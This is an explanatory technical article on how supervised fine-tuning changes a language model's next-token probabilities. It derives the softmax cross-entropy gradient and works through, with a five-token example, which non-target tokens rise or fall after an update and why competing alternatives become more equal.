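# How supervised fine-tuning changes a language model's probabilities across its whole vocabulary

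## Next-token probabilities and what supervised fine-tuning trains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing, and trains that model further on example answers, one small piece of text at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists SFT as the second of four stages, after pretraining on web text and before training on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers. The *base model* is the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion.

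### From text to probabilities

A *token* is a piece of text that the model reads or writes as one unit, usually a word or part of a word. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of a word split into three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". The *vocabulary* is the full list of tokens, often more than 100,000 of them. Developers build it from a sample of text before training starts and don't change it afterward. English words are mostly single tokens, but words in other languages are more often split. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For simplicity, the examples below treat every word as one token.

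Liu defines a language model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris", but it also gives some to every other token, including "Lyon", "helicopter" and the closing bracket.

The network arrives at these numbers in two steps. At each position in the text it computes a *hidden state* $h$, a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) that carries everything the last layer will use to predict the next token. That last layer, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the language modeling head, is an *output matrix* $W$ with one row per token. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the token's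 *logit* $z$, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* then turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$z_i = W_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example using the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

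An exponential is never zero, so no token has a probability of exactly zero. Adding the same number to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. But raising a single logit changes every probability, because they all share a denominator that includes that logit's exponential. If the logit of "all" rises from 1.2 to 2.2 and the other three stay the same, the probability of "all" rises to 0.68 and each of the others falls to 57% of its previous value.

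To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the textbook example, if the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

Small probabilities matter because generating an answer takes many draws. If 1% of the probability at every position lies on tokens that would spoil the answer, the chance of drawing at least one of them over 100 tokens is 63%. Jurafsky and Martin attribute the odd sentences produced by plain random sampling to this long tail of rare tokens. The most common remedy is to divide all the logits by a number below 1 before the softmax, which shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more likely.

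### What an SFT example looks like

An SFT example is a prompt paired with an answer that a person or another model has written. Lambert illustrates the effect of fine-tuning with a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy, whereas a fine-tuned model answers "Paris". A large SFT dataset, such as the one for the open model Tülu 3, has around a million examples.

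The chat template is code that joins the prompt and answer into one sequence of tokens and adds special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The marker that ends the assistant's turn usually counts as part of the answer, so the model also learns where to stop. In an exercise Lambert describes, the base version of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, at first rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed turn markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers properly.

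### The loss

Take a vocabulary of just five tokens, and a position in an answer at which the model gives them the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Loss if this token is the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| E | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The token that the example contains at this position is the *target token*, $y$. The other four are the *non-target tokens*. The *loss* is the number that training tries to bring down, and for SFT it is

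$$-\log p(y)$$

with the natural logarithm. It would be zero if the target token had all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the example contains A, the loss is a mild 0.36. If it contains E, the loss is almost thirteen times as large. Each halving of the probability adds the same 0.69, so a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 costs as much as a drop from 0.70 to 0.35.

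The same formula can also be derived from the *one-hot target*, the distribution the model should have according to the example, with probability 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, multiplies the logarithm of each token's probability under the model by that token's probability in the target, then adds up the results with a minus sign. Every term except the target token's is multiplied by zero, which leaves $-\log p(y)$. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that this target assumes the example's token is the only correct continuation. That is rarely true, because most questions have several good answers, most of which can be phrased well in several ways.

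Because of the zeros, the loss also doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread. If the target is C, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.90 is mostly on A or split evenly among the other four tokens.

### Which positions count, and what comes before them

For a whole answer the losses at its positions add up. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the SFT loss is

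$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum of the logarithms of probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so $L$ is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, sampling one token at a time, would write exactly this answer. In practice, trainers average the losses in different ways. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) averages within each example first, which gives a token in a short answer more weight than a token in a long one.

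The part after the bar in the formula means that the model predicts each token of the answer given the example's own earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model's most likely first token is "It". Training computes the loss on "The", then computes the loss on the second token with "The" as the first. An example answer supplies correct next tokens only for its own beginnings, so if "It" were kept as the first token, the example's second token, "capital", would no longer fit, because "It capital" is not a sensible start to a sentence.

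This is usually called *teacher forcing*. Jurafsky and Martin liken it to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and, after each miss, is told the right piece before going on. Teacher forcing also takes little compute, because the whole answer is known in advance and the network can compute its predictions for all the positions in one pass. Even *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026), a method that blends the model's own predictions into the text it trains on, computes each of those predictions from the example's true prefix.

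SFT on other people's answers creates a mismatch between training and use. When the model writes for a user, it continues from the tokens it has already drawn, including any mistakes, and this training gives it little practice at that. An ordinary SFT dataset is not *on-policy data*, which is text sampled from the model being trained.

The model reads the prompt tokens, but trainers normally leave their positions out of the loss, so the sum above runs over the answer only. They do this because the model is being trained to answer users, not to predict what users will type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. In a conversation with several turns, some trainers include every assistant turn in the loss and others include only the last. The prompt still affects training, because the hidden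 states in the answer depend on it, so a correction to the answer can also change how the network processes the prompt.

Training only on the answer is conventional but not necessary. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained 525 models with different weights on the prompt's loss and the answer's loss, covering 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. The usual setting (zero weight on the prompt, full weight on the answer) never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by about 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the advantage of the alternatives, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, picked after the scores were known. On individual benchmarks, a prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of 75 cases, although only 5 of the 35 settings used it. The results therefore seem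 to be stronger evidence against giving the answer full weight, which was best in only 18 of the 75 cases, than against ignoring the prompt.

Apart from how the prompt is treated, none of this is specific to fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) even calls SFT "no different from pre-training", except mainly that the dataset is smaller and better.

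### Gradient steps, and ways to measure a change

The loss measures how badly the model predicted. Training reduces it by changing the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, including those in the output matrix. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and a gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* is the multiplier that sets the size of the step. For OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

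A plain gradient step is a simplification of real training. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the default method is AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight using that weight's past gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, rather than the weights, is called the *logit gradient*. For SFT, it equals the model's probabilities minus the one-hot target.

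*Entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0.94 for the five tokens above. It would be 1.61 if all five were equally likely, and zero if one of them had all the probability.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$, as $\sum_i P_i \log (P_i/Q_i)$, and the order matters. With the one-hot target for C as $P$ and the five-token distribution as $Q$, it is 2.30, the same as the loss. Swapping them makes it infinite, because the model gives some probability to tokens whose probability is zero in the one-hot target.

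SFT is usually compared with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known solution to a maths problem, determines the reward. The *advantage* is how much better or worse a sampled answer or token scored than a baseline, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Its sign determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote, and its size determines how strongly.

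If the training example contains C, and a training step raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.12, the other four tokens (A, B, D and E) must lose 0.02 in total because all five probabilities still add up to 1. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as raising the probabilities of target tokens and lowering those of all other tokens in the vocabulary. But the arithmetic fixes only the total loss, not how the other four tokens divide it or even whether each of them loses anything.

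## The gradient at a single token position

The SFT loss at a position depends only on the target token's probability, but that probability is a fraction with every token's logit in its denominator. Substituting the softmax formula into $-\log p(y)$ splits the loss into two terms:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The first term contains only the target token's logit. The second is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which also includes every other token's logit. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) note in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* that the second term doesn't depend on which token is the target.

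### From the loss to the logit gradient

The logit gradient has one entry for each token $v$ in the vocabulary: the derivative of $L$ with respect to $z_v$. The first term, $-z_y$, contributes −1 if $v$ is the target token and 0 otherwise. For the second term, the derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, and only one term of the sum contains $z_v$, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} \log \sum_u e^{z_u} = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} = p_v$$

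which is the softmax again. Adding the two contributions gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. For the five-token example, the entries are as follows.

| Token | Probability | Gradient if the target is C | Gradient if the target is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
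| C | 0.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| E | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that token's logit increases. If the target is C and A's logit goes up by 0.01 while the other four stay fixed, the loss goes up by about 0.007. The same increase in E's logit adds only 0.0001. A gradient step moves against the sign of each entry, so if training could change the logits directly, a step of size 0.1 would raise C's logit by 0.09, lower A's by 0.07 and lower E's by 0.001. In practice, training changes the weights, which in turn change the logits, but this position's contribution to the update is calculated from these five numbers.

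B, D and E have the same entries in both columns because changing the target only changes which token gets the −1. In both columns, B's gradient depends only on the probability the model assigns to B, so B gets a downward push of 0.15 whether it is a sensible alternative to the example's token or nonsense.

Papers that maximise $\log p(y)$ instead of minimising the loss use the same vector with the opposite sign, which is the one-hot target minus the probabilities. Cho uses this form in *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax*, and says his favourite reason for liking the softmax is that this learning signal is so easy to interpret.

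A lower loss doesn't require all five logits to move. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, a paper on editing facts in a trained model, point out that the loss falls if the target's logit rises or if the non-target logits fall. Doubling C's probability to 0.20, for example, lowers the loss from 2.30 to 1.61. Raising only C's logit, by 0.81, would do this and leave A's probability at 0.62 and B's at 0.13. Lowering only A's logit, by 1.25, would also do it, but would leave A at 0.40 and B at 0.30. The gradient is the mixture of such moves that lowers the loss fastest for a given small amount of movement in the logits (measured as the length of the vector of changes), and it both raises C's logit and lowers A's.

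### Zero sum and length

The entries of the logit gradient always add up to zero, because the probabilities and the one-hot target each add up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss, which also implies that the entries add up to zero. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses this property in a proof, along with the fact that only the observed token's entry is negative.

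The upward push on the target therefore equals the total downward push on all other tokens, and both are $1 - p_y$. When C is the target, both are 0.90, and the downward push on A is 0.70. When A is the target, both are only 0.30. As the target's probability approaches 1, every entry in the gradient shrinks towards zero.

As the target token becomes less probable, the loss keeps growing, but the upward push on the token's logit levels off, approaching 1 without reaching it. If the example contained E, the loss would be 4.61, twice the loss for C, but the push would be 0.99, compared with 0.90 for C.

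The overall size of the gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared length is

$$(1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v^2$$

The non-target probabilities are positive and add up to $1 - p_y$, so the sum of their squares is between zero and $(1 - p_y)^2$. The gradient's squared length is therefore between $(1 - p_y)^2$ and $2(1 - p_y)^2$. For target C it is 1.32, between 0.81 and 1.62, and for target A it is 0.124, between 0.09 and 0.18.

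*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly tighter lower bound, $\frac{N}{N-1}(1 - p_y)^2$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. The gradient reaches this bound when all the non-target tokens are equally likely. With five tokens and target C, the bound is 1.01 instead of 0.81, but with 100,000 tokens the correction is negligible. The upper bound corresponds to a single non-target token having all the remaining probability, which a softmax can approach but never reach. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where the same vector is multiplied by a weight that is usually close to the advantage.

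For a given $p_y$, the longest possible gradient is only about 1.41 times as long as the shortest, so the gradient's length depends mostly on the target token's probability. It also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens, which doesn't affect the loss. At the same $p_y$, the gradient is somewhat longer when the model strongly favours one wrong token than when it is undecided between many.

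### Any other target distribution

Nothing in the derivation requires a one-hot target. Let $Q$ be any fixed distribution over the vocabulary, where "fixed" means that the calculation treats it as a constant when it differentiates the loss. The cross-entropy is then

$$-\sum_v Q_v \log p_v = -\sum_v Q_v z_v + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The second term is the same as before, because the $Q_v$ add up to 1. Differentiating gives

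$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - Q_v$$

Suppose $Q$ gives C a probability of 0.90 and B a probability of 0.10. The entries become +0.70 for A, +0.05 for B, −0.80 for C, +0.04 for D and +0.01 for E. They still add up to zero, but the downward push on B is a third of what it was. If $Q$ gave B more than the 0.15 the model already gives it, B would be pushed up.

The gradient is zero only when $p$ equals $Q$, so $Q$ is the distribution at which training on this position alone would stop. Ordinary SFT uses a one-hot target, which the model can never match because a softmax can't produce a probability of exactly 1. The gradient therefore shrinks as the model grows more confident in the target token, but it never reaches zero.

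Xie, Ban and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to find the target from the gradient, in *A Unifying Lens on SFT Through Target Distribution Design*, a web page that accompanies their paper. If another loss has logit gradient $g$, the target $Q_v = p_v - g_v$ would produce the same update. This recovers the one-hot target for the standard SFT loss, and shows what target a modified loss trains the model towards.

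### A formula with log-probabilities

The gradient with respect to the network's weights, written $\theta$, follows from the logit gradient by the chain rule. With $\nabla_\theta z_v$ for the list of derivatives of token $v$'s logit with respect to each weight,

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) \nabla_\theta z_v$$

Fu and colleagues, whose description of SFT as lowering the probability of every non-target token has already come up, support it with a derivation in an appendix. For a single position, their result is

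$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]\right) \nabla_\theta \log p_v$$

The coefficients are the same, but they multiply the gradients of log-probabilities instead of logits. This looks like a mistake, because a log-probability and a logit respond differently to a change in the weights. In fact both formulas are correct. The two kinds of gradient are related by

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_v = \nabla_\theta z_v - \sum_u p_u \nabla_\theta z_u$$

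an identity that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses in a proof that gradients stay bounded. The sum being subtracted on the right doesn't depend on $v$. In Fu and colleagues' formula every token's coefficient multiplies this same vector, and since the coefficients add up to zero, it drops out. What remains is the formula with logits.

The version with log-probabilities is harder to interpret, though. Its $p_v$ terms cancel as a group:

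$$\sum_v p_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v = \sum_v \nabla_\theta p_v = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Only $-\nabla_\theta \log p_y$ is left, which is the gradient of the loss as originally defined. The other terms cancel because the gradients of all the probabilities add up to zero, which is a step in Fu and colleagues' derivation. Multiplying all the $p_v$ in their formula by 100, or by −1, would therefore give exactly the same gradient, so the coefficient of 0.15 in front of $\nabla_\theta \log p_B$ can't be the strength of a separate push on B. In the version with logits, doubling B's coefficient does change the gradient if each logit can move on its own.

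Fu and colleagues show that the downward push on each non-target token's logit is proportional to the token's current probability. They also describe the drop in the probability itself as "proportional to its current probability", but their derivation doesn't establish this. If all the non-target probabilities fell in proportion to their size, the ratios between them would stay the same, which would require their logits to move by the same amount. But the gradient pushes A's logit down 70 times as hard as E's. Because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, a token's probability can even rise while its logit falls, if the logits of more probable tokens fall further.

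### No reward and no penalty

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, describe the same loss in terms that seem to contradict this picture. They treat the prediction of one token as a complete reinforcement learning problem, in which the model draws a token $a$ and receives a reward $r(a)$. The standard policy gradient, which raises the expected reward, is

$$\sum_a p_a \, r(a) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_a$$

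Wu and colleagues then work out which reward would make the expected policy gradient equal $\nabla_\theta \log p_y$, the direction in which SFT moves the weights. The reward is $1/p_y$ for the target token and zero for every other token. In the example with target C, the model draws C a tenth of the time and gets a reward of 10 when it does. They contrast this with reinforcement learning that explicitly penalises bad choices. On their account, non-target tokens lose probability only through normalisation, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

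One paper describes a separate decrease for each non-target token, and the other describes no signal for them at all, but the two gradients are the same. As shown above, $\sum_a p_a \nabla_\theta \log p_a$ is zero, so subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Reinforcement learning routinely subtracts a baseline from the reward in this way, and the result is called the advantage. Here the average reward is 0.10 × 10 = 1. With that as the baseline, C has an advantage of +9 and each of the other tokens has an advantage of −1. Multiplying each advantage by the token's probability gives +0.90 for C, −0.70 for A, −0.15 for B, −0.04 for D and −0.01 for E. These are Fu and colleagues' coefficients with the sign reversed, because policy gradient updates increase the reward and SFT updates decrease the loss.

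The two formulas therefore differ by a baseline of 1, and the gradient is the same whether non-target tokens receive no reward or a penalty. In actual reinforcement learning, the choice of baseline matters in practice because the model samples only a few answers, and a good baseline makes the estimated gradient less noisy. SFT computes the sum over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling, so the baseline cancels exactly.

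Normalisation enters the loss through the term $\log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, whose derivative with respect to the logit $z_v$ is $p_v$. The push on a non-target token is therefore the effect of normalisation. Wu and colleagues also write that the loss suppresses all the non-target tokens "uniformly". This is true of the reward they derive, which is zero for each of these tokens, but not of the pushes on the logits, which vary with $p_v$.

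### How many tokens get a push of any size

Every entry of the logit gradient is nonzero, and computing all of them takes a lot of memory. With the 256,000-token vocabulary of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, the gradient for a batch of 8,192 tokens has about 2.1 billion entries. In tests by Wijmans and colleagues, a straightforward implementation needed 28 GB of memory to compute the loss and its gradient.

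Almost all of these entries are tiny. Wijmans and colleagues set a threshold of $2^{-12}$, or about 0.00024, because smaller values tend to be lost to rounding in the 16-bit number format they use. Since the probabilities add up to 1, at most 4,096 tokens can be above this threshold at any position. In the models they examined, fewer than 0.02% of the probabilities were above it, which is about 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 256,000. The average probability also fell below the threshold by about the 50th most likely token. Godey and Artzi found a similar shape, with a few large entries and a long tail of small ones, when they averaged the logit gradients of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, over web documents.

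Wijmans and colleagues used this to compute the gradient faster. Their program divides the gradient into blocks and skips any block whose entries are all below the threshold. In the Gemma 2 test, this cut the time for the gradient from 314 to 100 milliseconds. They then fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, and got training loss curves almost indistinguishable from those of the full calculation.

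This is good evidence that fine-tuning can fit its examples without the smallest pushes, but weaker evidence that those pushes have no effect. The loss at each position depends only on the target token's probability, so a slow drift among tokens that the examples never use would barely change it. Small pushes can also add up across the vocabulary. For example, 100,000 tokens with a probability of one in a million each would together receive a downward push of 0.1, as much as one token with a probability of 0.1.

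In pretraining, however, the filter made the models' predictions on held-out text worse. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this partly to rounding errors and partly to the skipped blocks. Tokens that rarely or never appear in the training text are hardly ever the target, so nearly all their training comes from tiny downward pushes, and with the filter on, the output matrix received no gradient for them. Restoring the skipped gradient entries and summing more precisely made the results match those of the full calculation.

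## What one update does to each token's probability

Suppose the target is C and the model gives most of its probability to A. A gradient step lowers the logits of A, B, D and E, but only A becomes less likely. Most of the decrease is in A's logit, and A contributes most of the softmax denominator, so the denominator shrinks by a larger proportion than the exponentials of B, D and E, and their probabilities rise.

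For example, consider a step of size 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so we can start with exponentials equal to the probabilities and a denominator of 1. The step lowers B's exponential by 1.5% and A's by 6.8%, and raises C's by 9.4%. The denominator falls by 4%, to 0.960. Because B's exponential falls by less than the denominator, B's probability rises from 0.150 to 0.154.

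### The first-order change

Suppose training could change the five logits directly, each independently of the others. A step of size $\eta$ then changes them by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v\right)$$

This $\eta$ multiplies changes in logits, so it isn't comparable with a learning rate such as 0.00001, which multiplies changes in the network's weights.

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to $z_u$ is $p_u$, so for a small step it changes by

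$$\sum_u p_u \Delta z_u = \eta\left(p_y - \sum_u p_u^2\right)$$

Subtracting this from the change in the logit gives, for a non-target token,

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\left(\sum_u p_u^2 - p_y - p_v\right)$$

and for the target token

$$\Delta \log p_y \approx \eta\left(1 - 2p_y + \sum_u p_u^2\right)$$

The error in both is of order $\eta^2$. Multiplying a token's log-probability change by its probability gives the change in probability. In the example, $\sum_u p_u^2$ is 0.5242, and the changes, in units of $\eta$, are as follows.

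| Token | Probability | Change in log-probability, target C | Change in probability, target C | Change in log-probability, target A | Change in probability, target A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.276 | −0.193 | +0.124 | +0.087 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.274 | +0.041 | −0.326 | −0.049 |
| C | 0.10 | +1.324 | +0.132 | −0.276 | −0.028 |
| D | 0.04 | +0.384 | +0.015 | −0.216 | −0.009 |
| E | 0.01 | +0.414 | +0.004 | −0.186 | −0.002 |

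With C as the target, A loses 0.193, and nearly a third of that goes to B, D and E instead of C.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, prove the same result for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and a teacher model scores each token. Their update is the SFT step multiplied by an advantage, which is the teacher's log probability for the sampled token minus the student's. Setting the advantage to 1 and replacing the sampled token with the dataset's token gives SFT, and the proof still holds because it doesn't depend on where the token came from. They also checked the formula on random distributions over 100 tokens, and the predicted changes closely matched the measured ones.

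The target's own log-probability always rises. The loss is $-\log p_y$, and a small gradient step lowers it by the step size times the squared length of the logit gradient. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives this squared length as $1 - 2p_y + \sum_u p_u^2$.

A large rise in log-probability can still be a small rise in probability. If the target were E, its log-probability would go up by 1.50$\eta$, more than C's does when C is the target, but its probability would go up by only 0.015$\eta$. The bounds on the gradient's length imply that the target's probability rises by between $\eta p_y(1 - p_y)^2$ and twice that. Both bounds are largest when $p_y$ is one third. A target with a probability near zero therefore produces almost the longest gradient but almost no immediate change in what the model would write. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in real language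 models during distillation. After one training step, unlikely tokens often had large changes in log-probability but small changes in probability, and the probability changes were largest for tokens in the middle of the probability range.

### The threshold

The sign of a non-target token's change depends on which side of

$$\tau = \sum_u p_u^2 - p_y$$

its probability lies. Tokens with a probability above $\tau$ become less likely, and tokens below it become more likely. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold the "watershed". A token exactly at the threshold doesn't change to first order.

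If the target is C, $\tau$ is 0.5242 − 0.10 = 0.4242. A's probability is above $\tau$ and falls, while the probabilities of B, D and E are below it and rise. If the target is A, $\tau$ is −0.1758. Probabilities can't be negative, so those of all the other tokens are above $\tau$ and fall.

The sum $\sum_u p_u^2$ is called the collision probability because it is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* notes that it ranges from one over the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely, to 1, when a single token has all the probability. It is also the average probability of a token drawn from the model, since the model draws token $u$ with probability $p_u$. The threshold is therefore positive exactly when the target's probability is below this average.

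No token's probability is larger than that of the most likely token, $p_{\max}$, so

$$\sum_u p_u^2 \leq p_{\max} \sum_u p_u = p_{\max}$$

If the target is already the most likely token, $p_y = p_{\max}$, so $\tau$ is zero or negative and the probability of every other token falls. If the target is some other token, $\tau$ is at most $p_{\max} - p_y$, which is less than $p_{\max}$, so the probability of the most likely token falls. In that case, whether each remaining token's probability rises or falls depends on the whole distribution.

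Wu and colleagues give the usual summary of what SFT does to non-target tokens, writing that they "are forced to decrease" as the target gains probability. This is true of their total probability, and of each token when the model already favours the target. When the example contains something the model didn't expect, some of them don't decrease. Even when all of them decrease, they don't do so in proportion to their probabilities. With A as the target, B loses probability at a relative rate of 0.326$\eta$ and E at only 0.186$\eta$.

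In a real vocabulary, all but a few dozen tokens typically have almost no probability, so an update on an unexpected target can raise the probability of nearly every token. If $\tau$ is 0.42, all but a handful of tokens have probabilities far below it, and these probabilities all rise by nearly the same proportion, about 4% for a step of size 0.1. The effect is stronger when a confident model is wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.98 to one token and 0.01 to the target, and spreads the last 0.01 over the rest of the vocabulary. Then $\tau$ is about 0.95, and a step of 0.1 raises each remaining token's probability by about 10%.

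Each of these increases is tiny in absolute terms. A tail with 1% of the probability would have about 1.1% after that step. But the model becomes slightly more likely to produce a stray word from the tail, which is surprising because the gradient has lowered the logit of every token there.

Reversing the sign of the update reverses all these first-order changes. Lowering the probability of an unlikely token therefore mostly raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

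### Competitors become more equal

The threshold changes with the target, but the way a step changes the balance between two non-target tokens doesn't. Subtracting the formula for token $u$ from the formula for token $v$ leaves

$$\Delta \log \frac{p_v}{p_u} = -\eta\left(p_v - p_u\right)$$

The denominator cancels from the ratio, so this is exact even for a large step. The more probable of the two always becomes less likely relative to the other. A is 4.67 times as likely as B at the start, and a step of size 0.1 towards C reduces this to 4.42. A step of the same size towards D or E would have given the same ratio.

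The natural alternative is *proportional rescaling*, in which every non-target token's probability shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. One simple way to do this is to raise only the target's logit. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, prove that to first order this lowers all the other probabilities by the same proportion. Another is to mix a little of the one-hot target into the distribution, replacing $p$ with $(1 - \epsilon)p$ plus $\epsilon$ on the target. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that a step on the SFT loss in logits generally moves the probabilities in a different direction from this mixture.

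Proportional rescaling with the same 0.132$\eta$ rise in C would lower A by 0.103$\eta$, B by 0.022$\eta$, D by 0.006$\eta$ and E by 0.001$\eta$. The SFT step lowers A by 0.193$\eta$, which is 0.061$\eta$ more than C gains, and that difference raises B, D and E.

This levelling happens whether or not the alternatives are good. Suppose B is a reasonable paraphrase of the example's token, C, and E is nonsense. The base model makes B 15 times as likely as E, which reflects useful knowledge of the language, but the step moves that ratio towards 1 because B is the more probable of the two. The ratio doesn't affect the loss, which at this position depends only on C's probability.

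### Many small steps at one position

Repeating the step changes the probabilities, which changes the next step, so the first-order formulas don't simply add up. But if the steps are very small, there is an exact description of what happens to the non-target tokens. Write $w_v = e^{z_v}$ for a token's exponential, its probability before normalisation, and $Z$ for the sum of all of them. Let $t$ be the total step size so far. For a non-target token the logit falls at the rate $p_v = w_v/Z$, so

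$$\frac{dw_v}{dt} = -p_v w_v = -\frac{w_v^2}{Z}$$

The reciprocal of $w_v$ then changes at a rate that doesn't depend on $v$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{1}{w_v} = -\frac{1}{w_v^2}\frac{dw_v}{dt} = \frac{1}{Z}$$

Integrating gives

$$\frac{1}{w_v(t)} = \frac{1}{w_v(0)} + c(t)$$

where $c(t)$ is the integral of $1/Z$ and is the same for every non-target token. Training adds the same number to all their reciprocals. The order of the competitors never changes, so B gets closer to A without overtaking it.

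If $c = 10$ and the exponentials start equal to the probabilities, A's reciprocal rises from 1.43 to 11.43, so $w_A$ becomes 0.0875. B's reciprocal rises from 6.67 to 16.67, so $w_B$ becomes 0.06. The ratio of A to B falls from 4.7 to about 1.5, the ratio of A to E from 70 to about 10, and the ratio of B to E from 15 to 6.6.

The entries of the logit gradient add up to zero, so the update doesn't change the sum of the logits or the product of their exponentials. The exponentials of A, B, D and E have shrunk by factors of 8, 2.5, 1.4 and 1.1, so the exponential of the target, C, must have grown by the product of these factors, 30.8, from 0.10 to 3.08. Dividing this by the new total, 3.27, gives C a probability of 0.943.

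The table shows the five probabilities during training. The columns for $c$ of 1, 2 and 10 correspond to roughly 9, 17 and 150 steps of size 0.1. The last column shows the probabilities that proportional rescaling would produce if C ended at the same 0.943.

| Token | Start | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 10$ | Proportional rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.517 | 0.366 | 0.0268 | 0.0441 |
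| B | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.0184 | 0.0095 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.431 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.0088 | 0.0025 |
| E | 0.010 | 0.0124 | 0.0123 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |

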